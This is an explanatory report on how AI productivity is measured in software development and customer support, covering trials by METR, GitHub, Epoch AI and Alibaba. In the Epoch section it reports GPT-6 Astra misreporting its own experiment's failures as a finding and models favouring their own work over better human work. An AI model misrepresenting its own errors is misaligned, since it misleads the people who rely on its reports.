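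In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot in which every participant could use AI. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

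This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away. The pilot measures quality by the program's running time and compares the two groups' working times at the same level of quality. People worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, but with no group working alone, the pilot can't show whether Opus 4.6 itself saves time. It also used a single task whose result is unusually easy to score, and it counted only active time, not time spent waiting.

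METR also collected 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code in their ordinary work, to see whether transcripts could be used to set an upper limit on how much time agents save. Transcripts are easy to gather and include tasks that developers would never submit to a trial. But they don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, so somebody has to estimate that.

Researchers haven't settled on how to measure the productivity of developers who use AI. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can make developers more productive, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple, universal answer. Studies that focused on productivity mostly measured time or output, and much less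 often measured developers' satisfaction and wellbeing.

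## Counting finished software tasks instead of usable code

Counting finished tasks avoids some of the problems with timing developers. A developer with three agents running may not know how long each task took, but the system that stores a project's code records every change and its date. A company can therefore compare thousands of developers easily, but deciding what counts as finished is harder.

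The smallest thing to count is a line of code. Developers save a batch of changed lines as a commit, then submit one or more commits in a pull request to propose adding the change to the project. Automated tests usually check whether the new code gives the right results. Colleagues then review the pull request, and someone merges it into the main version of the program.

Line counts include duplicated lines, and commit counts include changes that the next commit undoes. Code can pass its tests and still fail in cases nobody thought to test. A merged pull request has usually satisfied a reviewer as well, but it counts even if nobody uses the new feature. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a newsletter article, describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. They estimate that AI autocomplete led to roughly 40% more commits.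 But commits are the third of six steps in their chain, after lines and files and before pull requests, projects and releases, so a rise in commits may not produce as large a rise in releases.

The count also depends on how developers divide up their work. Suppose a developer spends a week adding a password reset to a website, which needs a new page, an automatic email and a change to the database. The developer can submit this as one pull request or three. The website ends up with the same code either way, but a manager who counts pull requests will see three times the output if the work is split. The developer may have a good reason to split it, since small changes are easier to review.

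Counts can understate good work too. Someone who spends three days tracing a serious bug to a single wrong line gets credit for one small pull request, and someone who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones adds little code.

### What the Copilot trials counted

The simplest way to make a count fair is to give everyone the same task and the same criterion for finishing it. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) did this in the trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, where hired programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. They recruited 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. The other 50 could use anything else, including internet search.

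A server counted as finished once it passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see but not change. In each group, 35 people completed the task and the survey. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time was wide, from 21% to 89%.

Participants had little reason to do more than pass the tests. The pay was $160 for finishing within half an hour and fell in steps to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so anyone who spent extra time tidying their code could lose money. Peng and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the code, and they point out that Copilot could have made it better or worse. Several of them worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

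Participants in the trial underestimated how much Copilot helped them. They guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, which was less than the measured saving. Three years later, the developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI had helped them, so people can misjudge the benefit in either direction.

A web server that takes an hour or two isn't much like a job at a large company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials in which companies gave randomly chosen developers Copilot for their ordinary work. The companies were Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer that the researchers don't name. At the manufacturer everyone got Copilot within about six weeks, in random order. The main outcome was how many pull requests each developer completed per week:

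| Company | Trial period | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | +27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | Jul – Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to 138% |
| **Combined** | | **+26%** | **6% to 46%** |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The combined analysis covers 4,867 developers, but the intervals are still wide because weekly counts vary enormously. Most developers completed no pull requests in a typical week, while one at Microsoft recorded 892, presumably with some automation. Only Microsoft's trial shows a clear effect on its own, and it supplies nearly two thirds of the weight in the combined figure. Its developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week beforehand, so a 27% increase is about one extra pull request every four weeks.

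The 26% is also an estimate for developers who used Copilot because the company offered it, not for everyone who got the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails raised this to 42.5%. For example, suppose an offer raises average output by 10% across everyone who gets it and persuades 40% of them to use the tool. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the users' output must have risen by 25% (10 ÷ 0.4). A manager who buys Copilot for a whole department should expect the smaller average gain unless nearly everyone uses it.

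Accenture also abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Pull requests fell by 39% among Copilot users, but the standard error was 37 percentage points and the researchers had to guess who had used the tool. Including this trial lowers the combined increase to 21%. An increase in pull requests is still the most likely effect, but its exact size is quite uncertain.

Cui and colleagues couldn't read the companies' code, so they looked for indirect signs of its quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from 60% to roughly 66%. Copilot had no clear effect on how many comments reviewers left, how often changes clashed with other people's, or how long merging took. At Accenture, however, the share of successful builds fell by 17%. A build turns code into a working program and fails if the code contains certain basic mistakes.

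The drop at Accenture may be less bad than it sounds. Builds there rose by 92%, so developers may have been accepting a suggestion, trying to build the program and fixing whatever went wrong. That would produce more failed builds without making the submitted code worse. But it would also mean that a count of builds partly measures trial and error.

A completion count becomes more useful if you multiply it by the share of finished work that is good enough to use:

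**usable changes = completed changes × share that are usable**

If developers complete 26% more pull requests, they still produce more usable changes unless the share that is usable falls by more than 21% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.26). A team whose share was 80% would break even at about 63%. Companies that record only the number of pull requests can't tell whether their share has fallen that far. Microsoft's approval rates went up, so the trial gives no reason to think its developers completed more pull requests by lowering their quality.

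### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to merge

Tests measure the usable share of code directly only if the code that passes them is usable. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how often passing code is usable when AI agents write it alone. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a change to resolve each issue, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result.

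METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects whether they would merge the changes that had passed. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet from autumn 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. The projects had merged all 47 human changes years before, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so reviewers sometimes reject even good code.

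To allow for this, METR divided the models' results by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. After the adjustment, about half still weren't good enough to merge.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other parts of the program. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Fussiness about style probably doesn't explain all the rejections. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers thought was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half as high as the tests implied. Among the human changes, 85% met that standard.

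The tests could also have been too strict, in which case counting passing changes would understate how much good code the models wrote. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real pull requests sometimes accept only one solution, because a developer wrote them to check a specific change. METR checked for this by having maintainers review a few changes that had failed. The tests had wrongly rejected a good change for only one of 27 issues, so in this sample they were much more often too lenient than too strict.

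Half is probably too pessimistic for an agent with a developer supervising it. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer, whereas people normally revise their code after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Those developers could choose which changes to submit and fix them first. On the other hand, METR's maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require.

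It is unclear whether newer models narrow the gap. Across the five models, the share of solutions passing tests rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the share maintainers accepted, which would mean tests were becoming more misleading. But when METR removed GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, so it isn't evidence of a trend.

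Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since applied a similar standard to newer models and a wider range of work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the group's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager who counted submitted tasks would have recorded them all as complete, even though every one would still have needed revision or been unacceptable.

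In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. The report had a clear conclusion and would look complete to anyone who didn't check the experiment.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported November results averaging 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although these two leading models are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them decide when a task is finished.

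These are hard tasks from one small organisation, and models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A score of zero acceptable tasks therefore doesn't mean the models save Epoch no work.

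### Whether AI code is harder to change later

Merged code can still cause trouble months later if it's hard to understand or change. Programmers call this technical debt, because the time saved now has to be made up with extra work later. He et al. looked for it by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

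The method compares changes over time in projects with and without Cursor. If warnings about possible faults rise from 100 to 150 in a project with Cursor, but from 100 to 115 in a similar project without it, Cursor's estimated effect is an increase of about 30% (150 ÷ 115). This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected both projects equally.

In the first month after adopting AI assistance, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later development. A company that counted lines only in the first month would have missed the return to ordinary speed and the messier code that remained after half a year.

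Some of the extra complexity came from having more code, but complexity still rose after the researchers accounted for how fast each project was developing. The bigger weakness is that projects weren't randomly assigned to use Cursor. A team may adopt it just as it starts an ambitious new feature, which would add a burst of code and complexity even without AI. Matching projects on their previous six months can't rule this out, because plans for the feature may not show up in that data. The projects were also mostly small, with a median of three contributors, so larger teams with stricter reviews might avoid some of the damage.

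*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, found no such harm. Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

AI cut the median time for the original feature by about 31%. The new developers were slightly faster when they worked on code written with AI, and that code scored slightly better on an automatic measure of maintainability, but neither overall difference was statistically significant. So there was no sign that the developers who used AI saved time by writing code that was harder for others to work on.

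The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same feature to add, so they could test whether AI makes a given piece of work harder to extend, but not what happens when a team uses AI to add many more features over several months. Their design isolates AI's effect better, while He and colleagues' design covers the slow build-up of code that worries many developers. Neither study provides much evidence about the agents of late 2026, which write far more of the code and may also be better at cleaning it up.

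Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding* that much of the disagreement in this research comes from the age of the code. They propose that AI brings real gains on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. This fits Peng's trial, where developers built a web server faster with AI, and METR's, where AI slowed developers down on projects they knew well. It fits less well with the company trials, where developers completed more pull requests in their ordinary jobs. No study in the review was designed to test the idea.

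Their review also cites team data in which time spent on code review rose by 441%. Even if AI code is no harder to review, a team that produces more pull requests needs more hours of review, and delays can grow quickly when reviewers are already busy. Counting merged pull requests per author credits the author but leaves out the reviewer's time.

### What developers learn while finishing a task

Developers also learn from writing code, and they may learn less if AI writes it. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior developers. Participants had to complete short tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before, and half of the participants had an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

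The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished their tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Counting completed tasks would have shown no difference between the groups, and comparing completion times would have slightly favoured the AI group, even though it learned less.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people need to check AI's code. If this happened throughout a junior developer's training, the company might have more finished tasks now but fewer competent reviewers in five years. But the trial measured what people remembered right after one short session, so it can't show whether they would catch up with practice, or how much the lost knowledge matters if they always have AI to help.

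Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who just had it write the code. This suggests that people can get help with code and still learn, though more curious participants may have been likelier to ask for explanations and might have learned more anyway.

### Estimating the hours behind merged code

Weighting each pull request by how much work it would take by hand can improve a count of pull requests. Splitting a change into three would then make little difference, because the parts would total about the same number of hours. Epoch AI tried this with 7,524 pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026 in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read a description and sample of each change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate.

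It then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days included work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much by hand in a day, so by these estimates AI let people produce changes they couldn't otherwise have made in the time.

The year-earlier figure comes from only 101 working days, about two of which were above the limit. The share was 0.7% in the following quarter, with 422 days of data, so the rise to 8.2% is unlikely to be a fluke. The exact size of the share is less certain. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and nobody checked them against engineers doing the same work by hand. If the models' estimates were too high by the same factor throughout, the number of days above the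 limit would be too high, but the upward trend could still be real. If AI has made code longer, and the models give longer code higher estimates even when the work is no harder, part of the trend would be false as well.

Epoch AI explains that even perfect estimates would give only an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI wouldn't build the same things. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to write a very thorough set of tests in two hours. Writing them by hand would take 30 hours, so the estimated saving is 28 hours. But without AI, the engineer would have spent five hours on a basic set. The agent therefore saved three hours and produced better tests. The value of the extra tests depends on whether they ever catch any bugs.

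## Faster customer support without fewer repeat contacts

Support centres can find out whether they helped a customer sooner than software teams, which may wait months to learn whether a new feature was useful. Customers can rate a chat when it ends and come back if the problem isn't solved. A centre can therefore measure speed, customer ratings and repeat contacts, and AI can change one of these without changing the others.

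Suppose a customer's parcel is lost, and the company doesn't allow a refund until ten days have passed. An agent with an AI assistant spots the problem at once, explains the rule kindly and ends the chat in six minutes instead of eight. The customer gives the chat five stars, then contacts support again two days later because they still have neither the parcel nor a refund.

Only a minority of customers leave ratings, and their ratings reflect both how the agent behaved and what the agent was able to do. Repeat-contact data covers all customers, but it includes people no agent could have helped.

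### Happier customers with the same problems

Alibaba's trial in early 2024 measured all three. Ni and colleagues analysed 2.56 million chats by 5,940 agents, from the four weeks of the trial and the four weeks before it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, and most of their chats were about refunds. The assistant suggested two messages, one identifying the customer's problem and one proposing a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

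| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The effect of access is the difference between all the agents who got the assistant and all those who didn't. By this measure, the assistant saved about 3 seconds in identifying the issue and 5 seconds over the whole chat, which averaged nearly 8 minutes. A manager who looked only at time might have cancelled the assistant.

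But customers also gave higher ratings and had less to do when agents used the assistant. They wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the agent had said. Agents also replied faster near the end of the chat, after they had used the assistant. So the time saved understated the benefit, although the rise in ratings was also small, at 0.042 on a five-point scale.

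The 95% confidence interval for the effect of access to the assistant on repeat contacts runs from about −0.4 to +0.4 percentage points, so access is unlikely to have prevented more than four repeat contacts per thousand chats. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer didn't change. The assistant could help an agent find the right rule and explain it well, but it couldn't approve a refund that the rule didn't allow.

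### Why the effect of use is four times larger

Agents with access used a suggestion in about a quarter of their chats on an average day. About 18% of them never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. As in the Copilot trials, the researchers attribute the whole effect of access to use, so their estimate of the effect of use is about four times as large. The larger estimate may not apply to agents who have so far avoided the assistant.

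The larger figures also depend on the assumption that access to the assistant has no effect unless agents use it. Ni and colleagues tested this on agents who never used the assistant and found no statistically significant change in their results. That is reassuring for speed, but it is a weak test for ratings. These agents' estimated ratings gain was 0.039 points, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone, and was insignificant only because the estimate was less precise. The true effect of use on ratings could therefore be smaller than 0.184 points.

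### Did the best-rated agents get worse?

Ni and colleagues also divided the agents into fifths by their average rating before the trial. The lowest-rated agents seemed to gain a lot, while the highest-rated seemed to lose:

| Group by earlier rating | Chats with a suggestion used | Average rating before and during the trial, with access | Estimated effect of access on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 |
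| Second | 25% | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 22% | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 → 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 |

Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so an agent who met a few angry customers in the month before the trial could land in the lowest group by chance. That agent's ratings would tend to recover the next month without any help from AI, while the ratings of top agents who had been lucky would tend to fall.

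Low-rated agents without the assistant could show how large this recovery was. But the published analysis adjusts for each agent's usual rating and for each day, and lists no adjustment for how each group would have changed without the assistant. The estimated effect on the lowest group, 0.81 points, is about the same as the group's entire improvement of 0.80, so the estimate counts any chance recovery as an effect of the assistant.

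The effects are also suspiciously large. If the lowest group gained 0.81 points by using suggestions in 39% of chats, each of those chats must have gained about 2.1 points. Two suggested messages are unlikely to lift a typical rating in this group from 2.2 to 4.3, which is higher than the best agents' average before the trial. Chance recoveries don't bias the averages for the whole trial, because they should be about equally common among agents with and without the assistant.

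Other evidence suggests that the best-rated agents did worse, though. Their repeat contacts within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. Luck should matter less here because the researchers grouped agents by ratings, not by repeat contacts. These agents' chats didn't get clearly shorter or longer, so chat times alone would not have shown the change.

Ni and colleagues think the cause was divided attention. Agents had two or three chats open at once, and the assistant may have encouraged the best agents to leave one customer waiting while they started on another. The researchers estimate that using the assistant increased the time these agents spent in other chats by 27%, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1). The increase was clearest in the final part of the chat, where time spent in other chats rose by 31% and the agents' replies took 19% longer. About half the time, the agents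 switched to a chat that was just beginning, where the assistant was most useful.

The timing of the repeat contacts fits this explanation. Using the assistant raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points, with no clear rise in later returns. Someone who returns that soon may not have finished the conversation. Before the trial, chats with longer absences also had lower ratings and more repeat contacts, though the difficulty of the chats might have caused all three.

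Ni and colleagues found little support for several other explanations. The best agents didn't get noticeably worse suggestions, use more of them, take longer to decide whether to use them, or have more chats open. Even so, the researchers say their evidence is consistent with disrupted work but doesn't prove it.

### More chats an hour at a software company

Time saved per chat can also understate how much AI helps when agents handle several chats at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, shortened chats at the business software company by 3.7 minutes, or 8.5%. If agents handled one chat at a time, they could fit in about 9% more. But chats per hour rose by about 15%, because agents also handled more of them at once. Timing individual chats would have missed over a third of the increase.

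Problems resolved per hour also rose by 15%, from 1.97 to 2.27. The share of chats that agents resolved didn't clearly change from its usual 82%. There was also no clear change in customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who wouldn't. So on average, agents didn't resolve more problems per hour by helping each customer less.

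The staged rollout provides weaker evidence than a randomized trial of the same size would. Tracking the same agents over time removes lasting differences between them, but managers chose when each agent got the assistant and might have picked people who were about to improve. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 resolutions per hour when it was based on the date the assistant first reached an agent's team instead of the date the agent got it. The assistant probably helped, but the 15% gain is a rough estimate.

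The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 workers. The researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the workers who got the assistant with all those who didn't have it. The results were similar, but the comparison lost most of the benefit of randomization.

As at Alibaba, weaker agents gained most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear change. Their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better answer.

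The researchers checked whether luck evening out could explain the pattern. Raw output rose among agents at every skill level after the assistant arrived, whereas luck alone would have made the best agents' output fall. This is good evidence that the gains in output were real. But the check covered resolutions per hour, so it is weaker evidence about the small drops in quality among top agents. Two studies with a similar pattern make a real drop more likely, though its size is unclear.

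Measuring chat length would miss some of the benefits at the software company. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a supervisor, and fewer new agents quit. The researchers cite industry estimates that about 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year and that replacing one in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000. Keeping more agents could be worth as much to a company as shorter chats.

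Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely improved the most. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that workers can learn from AI on the job, even though the junior developers remembered less after using it for one short session.

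### When a fast reply makes customers suspicious

Faster replies don't always please customers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, covering 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the company gave agents access to the AI on many dates, and the researchers checked whether agents' characteristics predicted who got it earlier.

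Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions. For a brand-new agent, the researchers estimated that AI would cut reply times by about 70%. Customers' messages became more positive overall, notably when they wanted to cancel a subscription. In those chats, AI helped agents find out why the customer was leaving and suggest an alternative.

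People who complained repeatedly also got faster replies, but their mood barely improved. Their complaints came from continuing problems in the business, such as repeated delivery failures. AI could help an agent apologise better, but it wouldn't fix the deliveries. Alibaba's assistant had a similar limit, since it changed only what agents wrote.

Speed could even do harm when a chatbot had already failed to help the customer. If the human agent then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a machine. In these chats, slower replies improved customers' mood. A company that judged its agents by reply time would have rewarded the fast replies that made these customers more suspicious.

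### Alibaba's AI agent answers customers itself

Later in 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that talked to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this agent, which identified problems, asked questions and carried out standard solutions without waiting for a person to approve each message. A worker supervised each of its chats and could take over at any time. Software also monitored the chats for requests the AI couldn't handle and for signs of frustration, and handed those chats to the worker.

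The trial ran from 15 to 31 August with 647 workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise the AI agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from the trial and the two weeks before it. Only 5.8% were standard enough for the AI agent, and workers in both groups handled the rest themselves. Alibaba labelled the eligible chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare those chats with and without the AI agent.

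| | Eligible for AI | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Average rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not clear) |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | +2.3 points (not clear) | +0.2 points (not clear) | +0.3 points (not clear) |

The eligible chats saved time, but customers rated them much lower. The drop was about ten times the rise in ratings that access to the assistant had produced a few months earlier. A manager who saw only the time saved would have wanted more of these chats.

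The AI agent may also have left more problems unsolved. For eligible chats, the confidence interval for the change in repeat contacts runs from a decrease of about 0.6 points to an increase of 5 points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. This trial is therefore much weaker evidence than the first that repeat contacts stayed the same, and a modest increase is more likely than a decrease.

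The average rating across all chats hides the large drop for eligible chats. So few chats were eligible that slightly higher ratings for the rest outweighed the drop. If both effects stayed the same size, AI would lower the average rating once about 18% of chats were eligible. In practice the effects would probably change, since the additional chats would be harder for the AI, but handing them over would also free up more of the workers' time.

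Attention also seems to explain the improvement in the other chats. Workers who supervised the AI agent switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less in other conversations. One AI system at Alibaba may therefore have drawn the best human agents away from their customers, while another let workers concentrate on the customers who needed a person.

### What happened when a person took over

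Wang and colleagues also matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with similar ones that workers had handled alone. They matched them on things such as the type of problem, how upset the customer seemed at the start and the worker's past results:

| Who finished the chat | Share | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points (not clear) |
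| Worker, after an alert that the AI couldn't handle the request | 44% | +21% | −0.01 (not clear) | +0.4 points (not clear) |
| Worker, who stepped in without an alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (not clear) |
| Worker, after an alert about the customer's mood | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

The durations here are ordinary percentages converted from the paper's logarithms, which differ noticeably when changes are this large. (The same conversion would turn the 16.8% above into 15.5%.)

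All the time saved came from the 35% of chats that the AI agent finished alone. When a person had to step in, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. If the person stepped in after a technical alert, the customer waited longer but was about as satisfied and no more likely to contact support again. Frustrated customers waited about 50% longer, gave much lower ratings and were more likely to contact support again.

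These comparisons aren't randomized, and the last row probably makes the AI agent look worse than it was. The researchers selected AI chats in which the customer had become frustrated, then compared them with human chats matched only on how they started. Most of those human chats presumably went fine. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy with a person, so the AI agent didn't cause all of the difference.

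The top row has the opposite bias, because the chats that the AI agent could finish alone were probably the easy ones. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower. They were no more likely to come back, though, so the AI agent may have solved their problems as often as a person would. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how it communicated. Both measures are needed because repeat contacts don't show how customers felt, and low ratings could be mistaken for a failure to solve problems.

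Workers also seemed to put less effort into helping frustrated customers. They sent about nine messages after taking over, compared with ten in other takeovers, and took the initiative less often. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win such customers back. But alerts about a customer's mood also tended to come late in the chat, when there may have been less left to say.

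The way Alibaba paid workers may also have made their supervision less careful. For chats that weren't eligible for AI, pay depended on the number of chats multiplied by a quality bonus. For eligible chats, it depended only on the number, whether the AI agent or a person did the work. A worker with three chats open therefore had a reason to look after the ineligible ones first. But the same rule seems to have applied in the control group, so it can't easily explain why ratings were lower than the control group's.

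Workers who stepped in without waiting for an alert had better results than those who took over after an alert about the customer's mood. This may be because they acted before the customer lost patience, or because they chose chats they thought they could save. Wang and colleagues suggest training the software to notice frustration earlier. They also consider having some workers only supervise AI, which might make them quicker to step in. But those workers would deal with angry customers all day and could become less familiar with ordinary support work, and the other chats might lose the extra attention they had gained.

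Models have improved greatly since 2024. A newer one would probably need human help less often, so the AI agent might save much more time today. It might also communicate better. Repeat contacts could fall more slowly, because a better model still can't give a refund that company rules forbid or make a late parcel arrive.

Newer trials may show how much has changed. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, plan three experiments in which people or AI agents serve hired students playing customers. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial at a large technology company, randomly gave some sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including an assistant for live calls. Its researchers will look at customer satisfaction and whether customers keep doing business with the company, which could reveal unhappy customers who never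 contact support again.

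## Saving time on tasks that matter less

Time saved can be a poor guide to value gained, even when a company measures the time correctly and the work is sound, because people change what they work on when some tasks get quicker. A researcher who can make an interactive dashboard in ten minutes will probably make one, even if the project would have gone just as well without it.

### Three ways to measure the same speedup

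*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a note published by METR, separates three measures of uplift, or how much AI raises productivity. Uplift on old tasks compares how long a typical day's work from before AI would take with and without it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work people choose now that they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more a day's work is worth once people have rearranged what they do.

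METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests that take an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 33% (8 ÷ 6). The new day's work would take 12 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 50% (12 ÷ 8). As time saved, these are 25% and 33% of the unaided time. To find the uplift in value, we also need to know what the work is worth. METR assumes:

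**value = √(documents × pull requests)**

Under this formula, the engineer needs both kinds of work, and each extra pull request adds less than the one before unless the number of documents also increases. The day's value rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.66. Without AI, the engineer would have to work 11.3 hours to produce the same value.

The three measures move further apart when the speedup is larger. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI:

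| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| **Uplift in value** | **41%** | **124%** |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

With the fivefold speedup, the engineer could truthfully say that AI had tripled their speed, since the new day's work would take 24 hours by hand, but the value of a day's work has only a little more than doubled. A manager who timed only the old tasks would find an uplift of 67% and underestimate the benefit by almost half.

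The value figure falls between the other two because of what the engineer could have done instead. In the example where pull requests become twice as fast, the engineer could have kept the old mix with AI and finished 5⅓ of each, a third more than before. They preferred four documents and eight pull requests, so value must have risen by at least 33%. Before AI, they could have done two thirds of the new mix, or 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, but they preferred four of each. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, so value has risen by at most 50%. Economists have used this reasoning since the 1920s to work out how much better off shoppers are when some prices fall.

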